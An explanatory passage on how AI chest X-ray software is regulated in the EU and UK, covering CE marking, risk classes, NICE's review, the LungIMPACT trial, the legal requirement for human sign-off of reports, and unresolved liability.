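In the European Union, software for medical use needs a CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence on safety and performance. The rules require a clinical evaluation, which can draw on accuracy tests and reader studies.

A product's risk class is a poor guide to how much human checking it needs, so a hospital also has to read the intended use. Oxipit's ChestLink, which can report normal films without a radiologist, is in class IIb, the second highest of four. The version of qXR in LungIMPACT is in the same class, although it only supports a human reader.

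In the UK, an approved body designated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reviews the evidence on performance, safety and data protection, according to Nash and colleagues. The MHRA plans extensive changes to its rules for AI, covering evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

A product can be approved for sale without being recommended for use in the health service. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, reviewed chest X-ray AI and found too little evidence to recommend any product. According to Woznitza and colleagues, NICE named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer important clinical questions. The trial has since answered one of these, with a negative result for prioritisation. Its economic analysis and a planned comparison of using AI with not using it are still to come.

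In the UK, a CE mark doesn't allow software to issue reports that no human has read, because the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations separately require a human to sign every report. The regulations also treat reporting as a clinical evaluation, which includes what the result means for the patient, and software that analyses only the image can't provide that.

Nash and colleagues want regulators, professional bodies, companies and patients to agree on the safety thresholds that would justify changing the law. They propose that such software should be at least as accurate as the Royal College of Radiologists' standards require human reporters to be. Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation lets patients opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so hospitals would also need to keep a human reporting service for those who do.

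It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed cancer. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the clinician who uses the software responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no clinician looked at the film. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and no established legal framework settles the question. Patients seem wary too. In one survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.
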